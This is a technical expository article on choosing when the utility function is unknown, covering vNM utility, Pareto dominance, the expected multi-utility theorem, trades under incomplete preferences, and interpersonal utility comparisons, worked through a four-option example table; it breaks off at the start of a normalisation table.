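# Choosing under an unknown utility function: maximin, Pareto and other criteria, and the axioms behind them

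## Choosing when the utility function is unknown

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among options, given what the chooser believes and wants. Its standard tool is the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Most textbook problems assume that this function is known and that only the facts are uncertain, such as whether it will rain. But someone can know the facts well and still not know which utility function they should use. A travel agent, for example, may know every hotel on the coast but not what the client likes. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several criteria for such choices, from picking the option with the best worst case to adding up each option's utilities and picking the highest total. These criteria often lead to different choices.

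### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An option is something the decision maker can choose. An outcome is the result of that choice, described in as much detail as matters to whoever the choice is for. If the outcome depends on chance, the option is a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with known probabilities that sum to one.

Comparing lotteries requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are in value as well as how they rank, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One lottery gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery looks better. But if the numbers record only rank order, we can replace 5 with 10, which raises the second lottery's average to 5 and makes it look better instead.

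Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got the distances out of choices between lotteries. Suppose somebody would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and rather in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. Offer a ticket that gives some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent between the ticket and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at the bottom and Cardiff at the top. Write 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff, and Bangkok gets 0.75. That is also the expected utility of the ticket, meaning the utility of each prize times its probability, summed. For a lottery that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

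EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

A von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries in the order of a person's preferences. Not everyone's preferences have one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four conditions that together guarantee it. Completeness means the person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity means the comparisons never run in a circle. Continuity means that, given a best, a middle and a worst lottery, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one, as with the Bangkok ticket. Independence means that if p is at least as good as q, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not reverse the ranking.

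The 0 and the 1 in the holiday example were arbitrary. If Amsterdam were given 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would get 4. The new function is 4u + 1, and it ranks every lottery just as u did. Any other constant and any other positive multiplier would also work, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. So a vNM utility has no natural zero or unit. Someone who longs to visit Cardiff can have exactly the same numbers as someone who dislikes all three cities but dislikes Cardiff least.

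### Three situations with one form

A utility type is a utility function that may be the right one. The problem consists of a list of options, a list of types, and the utility of each option under each type. Quite different situations fit this description.

A travel agent may have to choose for a client who has definite tastes, but the agent has only a form with a few ticked boxes. Boutilier (2003) studies a program that makes decisions for a user and has only a probability distribution over the utility functions the user might have. A firm trying to learn what its customers want is in a similar position. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, point out that the firm usually has some observed choices between pairs of products and some survey answers, but that these rarely determine a full preference ranking. They propose keeping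 every utility function that fits the data and treating the whole set as the description of the customer.

A person may also be unsure of their own utility function. A patient choosing between regular check-ups and an aggressive treatment may have accurate figures for every risk but not know how bad the side effects would be to live with, because they have never experienced them. Jansen and colleagues describe how people can compare outcomes they know from experience, sometimes with a sense of how much better one is than another, but have trouble when an outcome is unfamiliar. Insua (1990), in *On the Foundations of Decision Making under Partial Information*, considers a broker choosing among six investments. The broker gives the best payoff a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, but can place the second-best only somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95 and the second-worst only between 0.30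 and 0.60. Each of the infinitely many functions within those bounds is a utility type.

A planner, such as a town council that owns one empty plot, may have to choose for residents who want different things from it. The council may know every resident's utility function perfectly, but it has several to weigh and only one plot.

The travel agent and the patient are each looking for the one right type, and a conversation with the client or a year of living with the side effects could rule out the others. For the council, all the types are right at once because they describe different residents, so more information won't reduce them to one. If an option has very low utility under one type, the travel agent who picks it risks disappointing the client, while the council that picks it is certain to disappoint a resident. One might reasonably want a different criterion for the two cases, or at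 least a different argument for the same criterion.

The table below gives four options and three utility types, few enough to check by hand. The main criteria do not all select the same option.

| Option | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Each row is an option, and each column is one type's utility function. Under type 1, A is best, D is second, and B and C tie for last. Under type 3, the order from best to worst is C, B, D, A. Each row shows how one option fares across the types. If the columns are guesses about one client, the 1 at the end of row A is the utility of booking A for a client who turns out to be type 3. If the columns are three residents, it is the utility the third resident gets from A.

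The entries are vNM utilities, so they also determine how each type ranks lotteries over the options. Type 1 is indifferent between D and a coin toss between A and B, since both have an expected utility of 7. Type 2 prefers the toss (6.5 to 6), and type 3 prefers D (3 to 2.5).

For now, we assume that the numbers in the table are comparable between types, so that a 4 is as good under type 1 as under type 3. This is a large assumption, because vNM utilities don't provide such comparisons. Multiplying the third column by ten would leave type 3's preferences over the options, and over all lotteries among them, unchanged. But the 1 in row A would become a 10, equal to the entry for type 1.

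### Unknown tastes and unknown facts

Most work on severe uncertainty concerns facts. Jansen and colleagues complain that the vast majority of studies in their field let the chooser's beliefs be vague but assume a precise utility function without much thought. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) deliberately studies uncertainty about facts. His planner has a given welfare function, which scores each state of society, but does not know what the policies will do. For example, the planner may not know how much damage a given amount of warming will cause, or how large the health effects of an illness are compared with the side effects of treating it.

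The patient can face both kinds of uncertainty, and different evidence bears on each. A large clinical trial would show how often the treatment causes nausea, but not how much this patient minds it. Insua's broker faces both kinds as well. Next year's payoffs depend on how active the financial market will be, and the broker can say only that the probability of very low activity lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Insua represents these vague beliefs with a set of probability distributions, and the broker's vague preferences with a separate set of utility functions. Expected utility can accommodate vague beliefs by leaving the p's unspecified and vague tastes by leaving u unspecified. In the table above, the p's are known and only u varies.

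In a sense, a client's tastes are just one more fact about the world, and much of the theory depends on taking that literally.

### Types as states and types as persons

Economists proved many of the relevant theorems for two related problems. The first is decision under ignorance. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011, first printed in 1972) describe it in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* as choosing an action when its consequences depend on an unknown state of nature. A state of nature describes everything relevant that the chooser does not control, and "ignorance" means that the chooser has no probabilities for the states. Milnor (1951) had already studied criteria for this problem axiomatically in *Games Against Nature*. The second problem is social choice, where individuals have their own utilities and the task is to rank alternatives for the group as a whole.

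Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, treats an option as a function d that gives an outcome d(ω) for each state ω. The chooser has one utility function u, so each option becomes a row of numbers u(d(ω)), with one column per state. To connect this to social choice, Maskin relabels state i as individual i, the option as a social alternative, and each number as the utility that individual gets from the alternative. This turns theorems about individuals into theorems about states, and he obtains some of his results this way. The same table works for utility types if each column stands for a type t and contains uₜ(x), the utility of option x under that type.

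The grids look alike, but translating one into the other requires assumptions, most importantly about scale. All of Maskin's columns come from the same function u, so a 4 in one state is as good as a 4 in another, and changing the zero or the unit changes the whole table together. With utility types, each column is a separate function that can be rescaled without changing the others. Treating types as states therefore requires a single utility function over combinations such as "option x, for a client of type t" that agrees with uₜ(x) everywhere. Boutilier points out that without one, a program that averages over the utility functions a user might have makes a decision that depends on the exact numbers used to represent each of them. Treating types as persons raises the same problem, because a utilitarian welfare function, as Manski defines it, adds up personal welfares that are already comparable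 between people.

A second assumption is that the chooser has no information about how likely each state is. Maskin's conditions include symmetry, which means that swapping the labels of two columns changes nothing. A council may accept symmetry as fair, since no resident should count for more because of their name. It is harder to defend for the travel agent. If nine in ten clients who tick "quiet" turn out to be of type 2, the agent cannot use that information under symmetry. Jansen and colleagues object for this reason to using a worst-case rule when the chooser has even partial information about probabilities.

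The readings also differ in how they treat duplicate columns. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) gives an example with two options worth (8, 2) and (1, 7) in two states. Splitting the second state in two by adding an irrelevant detail changes the rows to (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7). A condition called State-Individuation Invariance requires the ranking of the two options to stay the same. This is attractive for states because how finely one describes the world is fairly arbitrary, and Maskin writes that this kind of condition captures complete ignorance better than any other on his list. The travel agent can accept it with little trouble, since "likes the sea" and "likes the sea and owns a bicycle" may well be the same type for the purpose of booking a hotel. It is a strange requirement for the council, because two identical columns are two residents who happen to agree, and merging them removes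 one from the count.

The theorems also need a wide range of possible rows. Maskin gives a counterexample in which the chooser distinguishes only three levels of outcome (worst, middle and best). His criterion meets every condition on one of his lists, but it places the row (worst, best, best) above (middle, middle, middle). Leximin, the refined worst-case rule that those conditions single out when there are enough levels, does the opposite. With states, one can usually imagine an option that yields any outcome in any state. With utility types, the columns are fixed functions of the same outcomes, so if two types value most things alike, many rows of numbers will correspond to no option anyone could choose. A theorem taken over from the other settings may then fail to single out one criterion.

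### Axioms and characterisation theorems

A criterion is a rule for choosing from any table of this kind. An axiom is a condition on criteria, and very often it ties the choice from one table to the choice from another. For example, the condition that Maskin, following Milnor, calls column linearity requires that adding the same amount to every entry in one column leave the choice unchanged. If we add 5 to every entry in the third column above, the entries for A, B, C and D become 6, 9, 10 and 8, and a criterion that satisfies column linearity has to choose the same option as before. Much of the method's appeal is that one can ask whether such a condition is reasonable without having any particular criterion in mind.

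A characterisation theorem is a result that exactly one criterion satisfies a given list of axioms. Checking that the criterion satisfies them is usually routine, and the harder part is showing that no other criterion does. In Maskin's restatement of one of Milnor's theorems, adding up the columns with equal weight is the only criterion that satisfies four axioms: column linearity, symmetry, that choices come from a consistent ranking, and that an option is never chosen when another is better in every column. Another of Milnor's theorems replaces column linearity with three other axioms, one of them about duplicate columns, and the only criterion that satisfies the new list is maximin, the plain worst-case rule. Two people who disagree about adding up and maximin can therefore trace part of their disagreement to the axioms, because at least one of them has to reject column linearity or one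 of the three that replace it.

Researchers disagree about how much this justifies. In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) stress that such a theorem shows two descriptions of the same behaviour to be equivalent, and cannot make a rule better than it was. In their view, it can still persuade people. Someone who finds "maximise a function" an odd way to live may accept simple conditions such as transitivity, and then learn that the two are equivalent. The theorem can also draw attention to a weakness in a rule that had seemed harmless. They add that axioms which convince in one context may not convince in another, and the duplicate columns are a good example. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg are more critical, arguing that the theorems behind expected utility cannot justify the rule that people should maximise it.

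Because the axioms and the criterion are equivalent, a reader who accepts the axioms has to accept the criterion, and a reader who finds the criterion's choices intolerable has to reject at least one axiom. The theorem does not show which reader is being sensible. It also helps to know whether every axiom is needed. *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory* (Thomson, 2001), a guide to such studies, discusses this as logical independence. An axiom is independent if some other criterion violates it but satisfies all the rest.

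Different lists of axioms can also single out the same criterion. Milnor's characterisation of maximin uses a convexity axiom, which requires a criterion that selects two options to also select any available option whose utility is halfway between theirs in every column. Maskin characterises maximin without convexity. He instead uses an axiom that lets only the order of the entries across the whole table matter, and a mild axiom that rules out always choosing as if the best case will happen. Maximin still satisfies convexity, so anyone who thinks convexity is false must reject maximin whichever list they consider. Someone who merely sees no particular reason to believe convexity could still accept maximin because of Maskin's axioms.

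## Pareto dominance across utility types

None of the criteria in Milnor's and Maskin's theorems ever selects an option when another is better in every column. This is hard to object to. If one hotel suits the client better than another whatever the client's tastes turn out to be, the travel agent can rule out the worse one without asking any questions. The agent can do this before choosing a criterion.

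The unanimity ranking puts p at least as high as q only if every utility type does. It is incomplete because it does not rank two options when the types disagree about them. One option Pareto-dominates another (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) if it is at least as good under every type and better under at least one. An option is efficient if no available option Pareto-dominates it. One option strongly dominates another if it is better under every type.

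In the four-option table, C (4, 7, 5) dominates B (4, 4, 4), but not strongly, because type 1 is indifferent between them. This is the only case of dominance in the table. Types 1 and 2 prefer A to D, but type 3 prefers D. Types 2 and 3 prefer C to D, but type 1 prefers D. So A, C and D are efficient if the chooser has to pick one of the four options outright.

Unlike most of the other criteria, the unanimity ranking does not require utilities to be comparable between types, because it only compares numbers in the same column.

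### Efficiency when lotteries are available

Suppose the chooser can also toss a coin between A and C. The toss has an expected utility of 7 under type 1, 8 under type 2 and 3 under type 3. D has 7, 6 and 3, so the toss dominates D. No other mixture of A and C does, because the probability of A must be at least 1/2 to reach 7 under type 1 and at most 1/2 to reach 3 under type 3. With lotteries available, the efficient choices are A, C and their mixtures, because replacing B with C and D with the coin toss improves any lottery that includes B or D.

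Strong dominance gives a different result, keeping D and rejecting B. No lottery is better than D under all three types, for the reason just given. But a lottery with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C gives (4.6, 7.2, 4.6), which is better than B under every type.

The coin toss beats D only because each type judges a lottery by its average. The types must do so here because the entries are vNM utilities, but similar-looking tables can work differently. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) surveys software that pursues several objectives for a user whose utility function may be unknown. In one of its examples, some commuters care about their average over a month, while others cannot be late on any day. Suppose the columns of the table were three objectives, and a user needed at least 6 on the first and at least 3 on the third every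 day. D meets both requirements. The coin toss meets them on average, but each day it delivers either (10, 9, 1), which is too low on the third objective, or (4, 7, 5), which is too low on the first.

### The expected multi-utility theorem

So far we have derived the incomplete ranking from the types. We can also start with someone who cannot rank every pair of lotteries but whose preferences are otherwise orderly. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, give two reasons to allow for incomplete rankings. People may be unable to decide, like the patient who has never experienced the side effects, or they may have complete preferences that an observer can only partly identify, like the firm's customers.

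Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, looked for a single utility function that agrees with an incomplete ranking wherever that ranking compares two options. In the four-option table, the sum of the columns is such a function. It gives A 20, B 12, and C and D 16 each, so it puts C above B and the coin toss (18) above D, as the ranking does. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains that maximising such a function always leads to an option that no other available option beats. But the sum also ranks A above C, where the types disagree, so one cannot recover the original ranking from it.

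A whole set of utility functions can do better. The theorem, which Danan and colleagues credit to Shapley and Baucells (1998) and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), is about lotteries over finitely many outcomes. It says that a ranking is reflexive (every lottery is at least as good as itself), transitive, independent and continuous if and only if there is a convex set U of utility functions such that

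p is at least as good as q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every u in U.

A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. The ranking is complete if and only if a single utility function can represent it. So dropping completeness from the vNM conditions leads only to unanimity over a set of utility types.

The continuity axiom has to change a little, because someone with gaps in their preferences may find no ticket for Cardiff or Amsterdam that is exactly as good as Bangkok. The theorem instead requires comparisons to hold in the limit. If p₁ is at least as good as q₁, p₂ as q₂, and so on, and the sequences pₙ and qₙ approach p and q, then p is at least as good as q.

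The proof is mostly geometric. We can write a lottery over A, B, C and D as a list of four probabilities. Replacing lottery q with lottery p changes these probabilities by p − q, whose entries sum to zero. Moving from B to C is the change (0, −1, 1, 0), and moving from D to the coin toss is (½, 0, ½, −1).

First, independence means that whether a change in probabilities is an improvement depends only on the change itself. If shifting probability from B to C is an improvement, so is shifting a smaller amount, however the rest of the probability is distributed. (Inferring that the large shift is an improvement from the small one also uses continuity.) We can therefore collect all non-negative multiples of the improving changes in one set K.

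Second, the sum of two approved changes is also approved, by independence and transitivity. Suppose we start with a coin toss between B and D, which is worth (5.5, 5, 3.5). We move B's share to C, and split D's share equally between A and C. The result is a 1/4 chance of A and a 3/4 chance of C, worth (5.5, 7.5, 4), which is at least as good under every type. Since stretching a change or adding two changes never leaves K, K is a convex cone, shaped like a wedge with its tip at zero. By continuity, K includes its boundary.

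Now take a change d that lies outside K. By a standard result about closed convex cones, a flat surface through the tip of K separates d from K. The surface is described by a list of numbers u, one for each outcome. Multiplying each entry of u by the matching entry of a change and adding the products gives zero or more for every change in K, but less than zero for d. For a change p − q, this sum is the expected utility of p minus the expected utility of q, with u as the utility function. Let U be the set of all u for which the sum is zero or more on all of K. If p is at least as good as q, then every function in U gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. If it is not, then p − q lies outside K, and at least one function in U gives p a strictly lower expected utility than q. Unanimity over U therefore reproduces the ranking, including the pairs it leaves unranked.

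K is unique, because the ranking determines it, but U is not. Danan and colleagues state that two convex sets of utility functions represent the same ranking if and only if they generate the same closed cone, once we allow multiplying the functions by non-negative numbers, adding them together and adding constants. If the ranking is complete, this leaves only the usual freedom in a vNM utility, a constant and a positive multiplier. With several types, we could also add a fourth column to the table that is the sum of the other three, or duplicate type 2 a thousand times, without changing any comparison. The unanimity ranking therefore contains no information about how many types there are, how likely each one is or how many residents each one stands for. On the council, one resident with unusual tastes can block a comparison as effectively as a thousand who share them.

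Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, extended the theorem to infinitely many outcomes, provided they form a compact metric space (roughly, a closed and bounded one, such as all sums of money from 0 to 100). The theorem fails in some infinite settings. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), a weak form of continuity is enough for the theorem only when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions.

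### Weights that select an efficient option

We can assign each type a weight and score each option by the weighted sum of its utilities across types. If all the weights are positive, an option with the highest score is efficient, because any option that dominated it would score higher. Weighted sums are therefore a convenient way to search for efficient options, though whether the search finds all of them depends on which options are available.

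If the chooser can use any lottery over a finite list of options, every efficient lottery has the highest weighted total for some set of positive weights. In the four-option table, weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 give A and C 5.25 each, D 4.75 and B 4, so A, C and every mixture of the two share the highest total.

D fails this test. Its total is at least as high as A's only if 2w₃ ≥ 3w₁ + 3w₂, and at least as high as C's only if 3w₁ ≥ w₂ + 2w₃. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 4w₂, so the weight on type 2 must be zero. The other weights must then be 0.4 on type 1 and 0.6 on type 3, which give A, C and D the same total of 4.6. D ties for first place because the only type under which the coin toss is better has zero weight.

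So a weighted sum can select an inefficient option if we allow zero weights, but positive weights never select D, even though D is efficient when lotteries are unavailable. A third difficulty arises when the set of available utilities has a curved edge. Suppose a council can give two residents any pair of utilities on or inside a circle of radius 1 around zero. The point (1, 0) is efficient, since no other point gives the first resident as much as 1. But a weighted sum selects it only if the weights are 1 and 0. With any positive weight on the second resident, however small, another point has a higher sum, because moving a short distance t along the circle from (1, 0) can raise the second resident's utility by about t while lowering the first's by only about t²/2.

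Evren credits Aumann with showing that this cannot happen when the set of lotteries has only flat sides, as it does when we mix a finite list of options. Having infinitely many types can also create problems. Aumann's correction (1964) reports that one theorem in his original paper was false as stated but holds when finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

Evren wanted a set of utility functions in which maximising any one of them would lead to an undominated choice. The types in the multi-utility theorem do not guarantee this. A chooser who maximised type 1's utility over B and C alone could choose B, which C dominates. Evren's alternative theorem uses a different continuity condition and ranks p strictly above q only if p is strictly better under every function in the set, which is strong dominance. The search with weights then works for every convex set of lotteries. The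 drawback, as he acknowledges, is that the ranking may not place p above q even when p is at least as good under every function and better under some.

The same distinction matters for the software that Rădulescu and colleagues survey. When the user's utility function is unknown during planning, they recommend computing a coverage set, which contains at least one best policy for every utility function the user might have. If that function is a weighted sum of the objectives, A and C are enough, because no weights put D above both of them. If it may be non-linear and the software cannot randomise, the set must also include D, which the user with the two daily requirements would want.

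### Two rules for choosing from an incomplete ranking

An incomplete ranking does not always determine what to choose, but there are two natural rules for choosing from it. One permits an option if no available option ranks above it. The other permits an option only if it is best under some utility type or some weighted mixture of types.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the two rules when probabilities are vague and utilities are known, calling the first maximality and the second E-admissibility. In his example, a coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 whatever happens, a second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails. No option on his list beats the sure 2.35 at every probability in the range, so maximality permits it. But the second option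 has a higher expected payoff than the sure payment whenever the probability of heads is above 35%, and the third does whenever it is below about 41%. The sure payment is therefore not best at any probability, and E-admissibility rules it out.

Troffaes gives an argument for ruling out the option that pays 2.35 either way. Choosing the "0 or 4" option with probability 20% and the "3 or 2" option otherwise gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than 2.35. The two rules always agree when there are only two options or when the chooser can use any mixture of the options.

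D is a borderline case, because it ties for best at weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. If its utility under type 1 were 6.9 instead of 7, no weights would select it, although none of A, B and C dominates it. This would be a good reason to reject D if the chooser can toss a coin, but a much weaker one otherwise. A council that has to defend its choice of building may not be able to leave it to chance. D is then a compromise between A and C, and no single alternative is unanimously preferred to it, so it seems odd to reject D because of a lottery the council can't hold.

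Troffaes also points out that under either rule, learning more can remove permitted options but never add any. This depends on his definition of "better", which, after an initial screening, requires a strict advantage at every probability in the range. Under ordinary Pareto dominance, learning more can restore an option when there are ties. If the travel agent learns that the client is not type 2, the coin toss between A and C becomes only as good as D, so D is efficient again.

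### When nearly everything is efficient

The more types there are, the less they agree on. Suppose a fourth type reverses type 2's preferences, with utilities of 1, 6, 3 and 4 for A, B, C and D. B is now the best option under one of the types, so nothing dominates it. The coin toss between A and C does not dominate D, because under the new type the coin toss is worth 2 and D is worth 4. No other lottery dominates D either. All four options are therefore efficient, and unanimity gives the chooser no basis for picking among them. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, raises the same problem for economic policy. When people's own preferences are incomplete, many or even all ways of distributing goods can count as Pareto optimal.

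Mandler replies that adding up utilities can still give precise recommendations, without the policymaker filling the gaps in anyone's preferences. Suppose a council is choosing between a library and a pool. The first resident's utility is 10 for the library and 4 for the pool. The second resident is unsure, and their utility for the pool minus their utility for the library could be anything from −1 to 4. Unanimity doesn't rank the two, because the second resident may prefer the pool. But the library is ahead by 6 for the first resident and behind by at most 4 for the second, so its total is higher under every utility function the second resident might have. This comparison requires a common unit for the two residents' utilities, which the unanimity ranking does not.

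Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, also start from individuals and coalitions whose preferences may be incomplete, and add comparisons between only some pairs of people. They assume that if two groups with no members in common both prefer x to y, so does the combined group. The comparisons between pairs must therefore be consistent with one another, like exchange rates. If one unit for Ann counts as much as two for Bob, and one for Bob as much as three for Cara, then one for Ann must count as much as six for Cara.

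One could also accept that unanimity leaves some options unranked and treat it as only the first step. Evren mentions several models of choice in which people first find the options that no other option beats and then use another criterion to pick among them. But the first step is only useful if the list of types is reasonably short, because a chooser who admits every conceivable utility function will not eliminate anything.

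### Trades that end in a worse option

An incomplete ranking may also lead someone to trade their way to a worse option. Suppose someone holds C and accepts any trade unless the option they give up dominates the one they receive. They swap C for D because type 1 prefers D, then D for B because type 3 prefers B. They end up with B, which C dominates, even though nobody deceived them and they could have kept C.

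An obvious defence is to refuse every trade unless the new option is better according to the unanimity ranking. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule of this kind for people with vague beliefs, who keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under all the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who follows such a rule never trades C for D, and no chain of trades can leave them with something worse than they started with.

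Their choices may still look irrational to an observer. They will trade B for C, but they will not trade D for C or B for D. Someone who took each of these choices as a preference would conclude that they prefer D to C, C to B and B to D. Evren cites Mandler for the point that indecision can show up as intransitive choices in this way. The cycle does not harm them, since they never trade all the way around it, but the option they end up with depends on the one they started with.

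John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) treats a chooser like this as a committee whose members each have a utility function. His main example is a financial market. He argues that a market of utility-maximising traders is inexploitable, meaning that no series of trades can drain it of resources, even though the market as a whole does not maximise any utility function and its behaviour depends on its history. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker defends this view by saying that competition eliminates systems that others can drain, but does not similarly eliminate systems whose preferences depend on their history. The other speaker objects that this dependence makes a system pass up gains.

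The table contains such a case. Suppose a committee holds B. It can trade B for D today, and it can get C tomorrow only if it holds D. Type 3 vetoes the first trade because it would lower type 3's utility from 4 to 3. So the committee keeps B, even though making both trades would lead to C, which dominates B. All the members would sign a contract to make both trades, but it would have to be binding, because tomorrow type 1 would rather keep D (utility 7) than trade it for C (utility 4).

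In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell build on cases of this kind to argue that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts or commitments that complete them. If so, a system that avoided dominated strategies would end up maximising a utility function.

In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley accepts that the veto rule leads to dominated strategies in these cases but rejects the conclusion, because the post considers only that rule. The rule is myopic because it compares the option on offer only with the one currently held. A chooser who looks ahead can compare whole plans. In the committee's case the plans end in B, D or C, and only B is dominated, so the chooser can make the first trade and then either keep D or go on to C. In the earlier chain from C to D to B, a chooser who remembers giving up C can refuse anything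 that C dominates. Avoiding the dominated option doesn't require a preference between C and D in either case.

The case for completing preferences is stronger when utility adds up over successive choices. On Monday somebody chooses between A and C. On Tuesday they choose between E, worth (6, 2, 0), and F, worth (0, 0, 1), and each type's utility is the sum over the two days. A is an efficient choice on Monday and F is an efficient choice on Tuesday, and together they give (10, 9, 2). But C followed by E gives (10, 9, 5). Choosing A over C lowers type 3's utility by 4 and raises that of types 1 and 2 by 6 and 2. Choosing F over E cancels those gains and raises type 3's utility by only 1.

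Comparing plans is enough here too. Someone who took A on Monday has to take E on Tuesday, and someone who took C may take either. But they have to remember Monday's choice, and after a few hundred decisions that is a lot to remember. Someone who used weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 on both days would take E on Tuesday whatever they had done on Monday, so they would not need to remember anything.

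## Comparing utility between types

Most criteria that go further than Pareto dominance compare utilities between types. To apply maximin to the four-option table, we must decide whether A under type 3, with a utility of 1, is worse than C under type 1, with a utility of 4. To compare averages, we must weigh a gain under one type against a loss under another. Both comparisons depend on each type's zero and unit, which are arbitrary for vNM utilities.

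### Rescaling one type

In the original table, the lowest entries for A, B, C and D are 1, 4, 4 and 3. Maximin therefore selects B or C, and C wins if we break the tie by the second-lowest entry. A has the highest average, 6.67. Multiplying type 3's utilities by ten, or adding 10 to them, would not change type 3's preferences.

| | Original | Type 3 times 10 | Type 3 plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 3's utilities for A, B, C, D | 1, 4, 5, 3 | 10, 40, 50, 30 | 11, 14, 15, 13 |
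| Maximin | C (tied with B) | A | A |
| Highest average | A | C | A |
| Efficient options | A, C, D | A, C, D | A, C, D |

Multiplying type 3's utilities by ten makes maximin and averaging swap their choices. Maximin now chooses A, whose lowest entry is 9, under type 2, while C's is still 4, under type 1. Averaging now chooses C, because its lead over A under type 3 has grown from 4 to 40, more than A's leads of 6 and 2 under the other two types combined. Type 3 now has more influence on the average but none on maximin, since it no longer has the lowest entry in any row. Adding 10 to type 3's utilities instead has the same effect on maximin, but it raises every option's average equally, so A still has the highest.

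### Comparable levels and comparable units

*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) builds on the work of the economist Amartya Sen and classifies comparisons by the rescalings that must leave the ranking of options unchanged. If a planner cannot compare the types, changing the zero or unit of one type's utilities changes nothing the planner knows, so it should not change the ranking either.

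We can compare levels, as in "type 3 is worse off with A than type 1 is with C", or units, as in "switching from C to A helps type 1 more than it hurts type 3". Either comparison can be available without the other. For example, we may know that one climber has gone up 300 metres today and another 200 without knowing which is now higher.

| What we can compare | Rescalings that must not matter | Criteria that pass |
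|---|---|---|
| Neither | A separate constant and positive multiplier for each type | Pareto dominance, or always following one type |
| Levels only | One increasing function for every entry in the table | Maximin, leximin |
| Units only | A separate constant for each type, one shared positive multiplier | Sums and averages |
| Both | One shared constant and one shared positive multiplier | All of the above, and sums weighted by rank |

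For example, replacing every entry in the original table with its logarithm preserves the order of all twelve numbers, so maximin still selects B or C. But the option with the highest total changes from A to C. Someone who can compare only levels has no reason to prefer the original numbers to their logarithms, and so has no basis for adding up either set.

A sum weighted by rank requires both comparisons, because we sort each row before adding its entries. Suppose the lowest entry in a row counts four times, the middle one twice and the highest once. A then scores 4 + 18 + 10 = 32, B 28, C 33 and D 31, so C wins.

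Suppose a complete ranking must respect Pareto dominance, treat the types symmetrically, and rank any two options using only the utilities of those two. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if only units of utility are comparable between types, the ranking must be by total utility. If only levels are comparable, leximin is the only such ranking that meets two further conditions, which ranking by total utility also meets. The first is that a type that is indifferent between all the options has no influence. The second excludes leximax, which works like leximin but starts with the best-off type. Under these axioms, the choice between total utility and leximin depends only on whether units or levels are comparable.

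If we can compare neither, one type's strict preferences must always decide, provided there are at least three options and the rule has to work for every possible table. This is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which he originally stated for rankings without any information about intensity. It also holds for vNM utilities, which do contain information about distances, as long as the ranking of two options depends on those two alone. A distance only means something relative to another distance, which requires a third option. For example, type 3 gives A and C utilities of 1 and 5, but by changing the zero and the unit we can turn these into any two numbers with the second higher.

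A shared zero does not help if it is arbitrary. Suppose we may add a constant to the whole table and multiply each column separately. If we add 1 to everything, double type 3's column, subtract 1 from everything and halve type 3's column, the utilities of types 1 and 2 end up unchanged but type 3's all rise by 1/2, so the zeros never matched. A zero with its own meaning, such as the outcome if nobody agrees, is more useful, and criteria that multiply utilities rely on one.

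D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that anyone able to compare people at all would be limited to comparing only levels or only units. vNM utilities give another reason for doubt. Suppose the scales of types 1 and 3 differ only in their zero and unit, and we know that a 4 under type 1 is as good as a 2 under type 3, and a 10 as good as a 5. These two matches fix the whole conversion, for both levels and units, just as the freezing and boiling points of water let us convert any temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

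One way to match utilities between types is to use judgments such as "it is better to be myself in this situation than to be you in that one", which Arrow called extended sympathy. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) points out that such thought experiments are highly subjective, and that it is unclear how far different people would agree on them. A normalisation replaces these judgments with a rule.

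### Scaling from worst to best

The most common normalisation gives each type's worst option 0 and its best option 1. We subtract the lowest utility in each type's column and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest. This removes any constant or multiplier, so we get the same result from any version of the table.

| Option | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Lowest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
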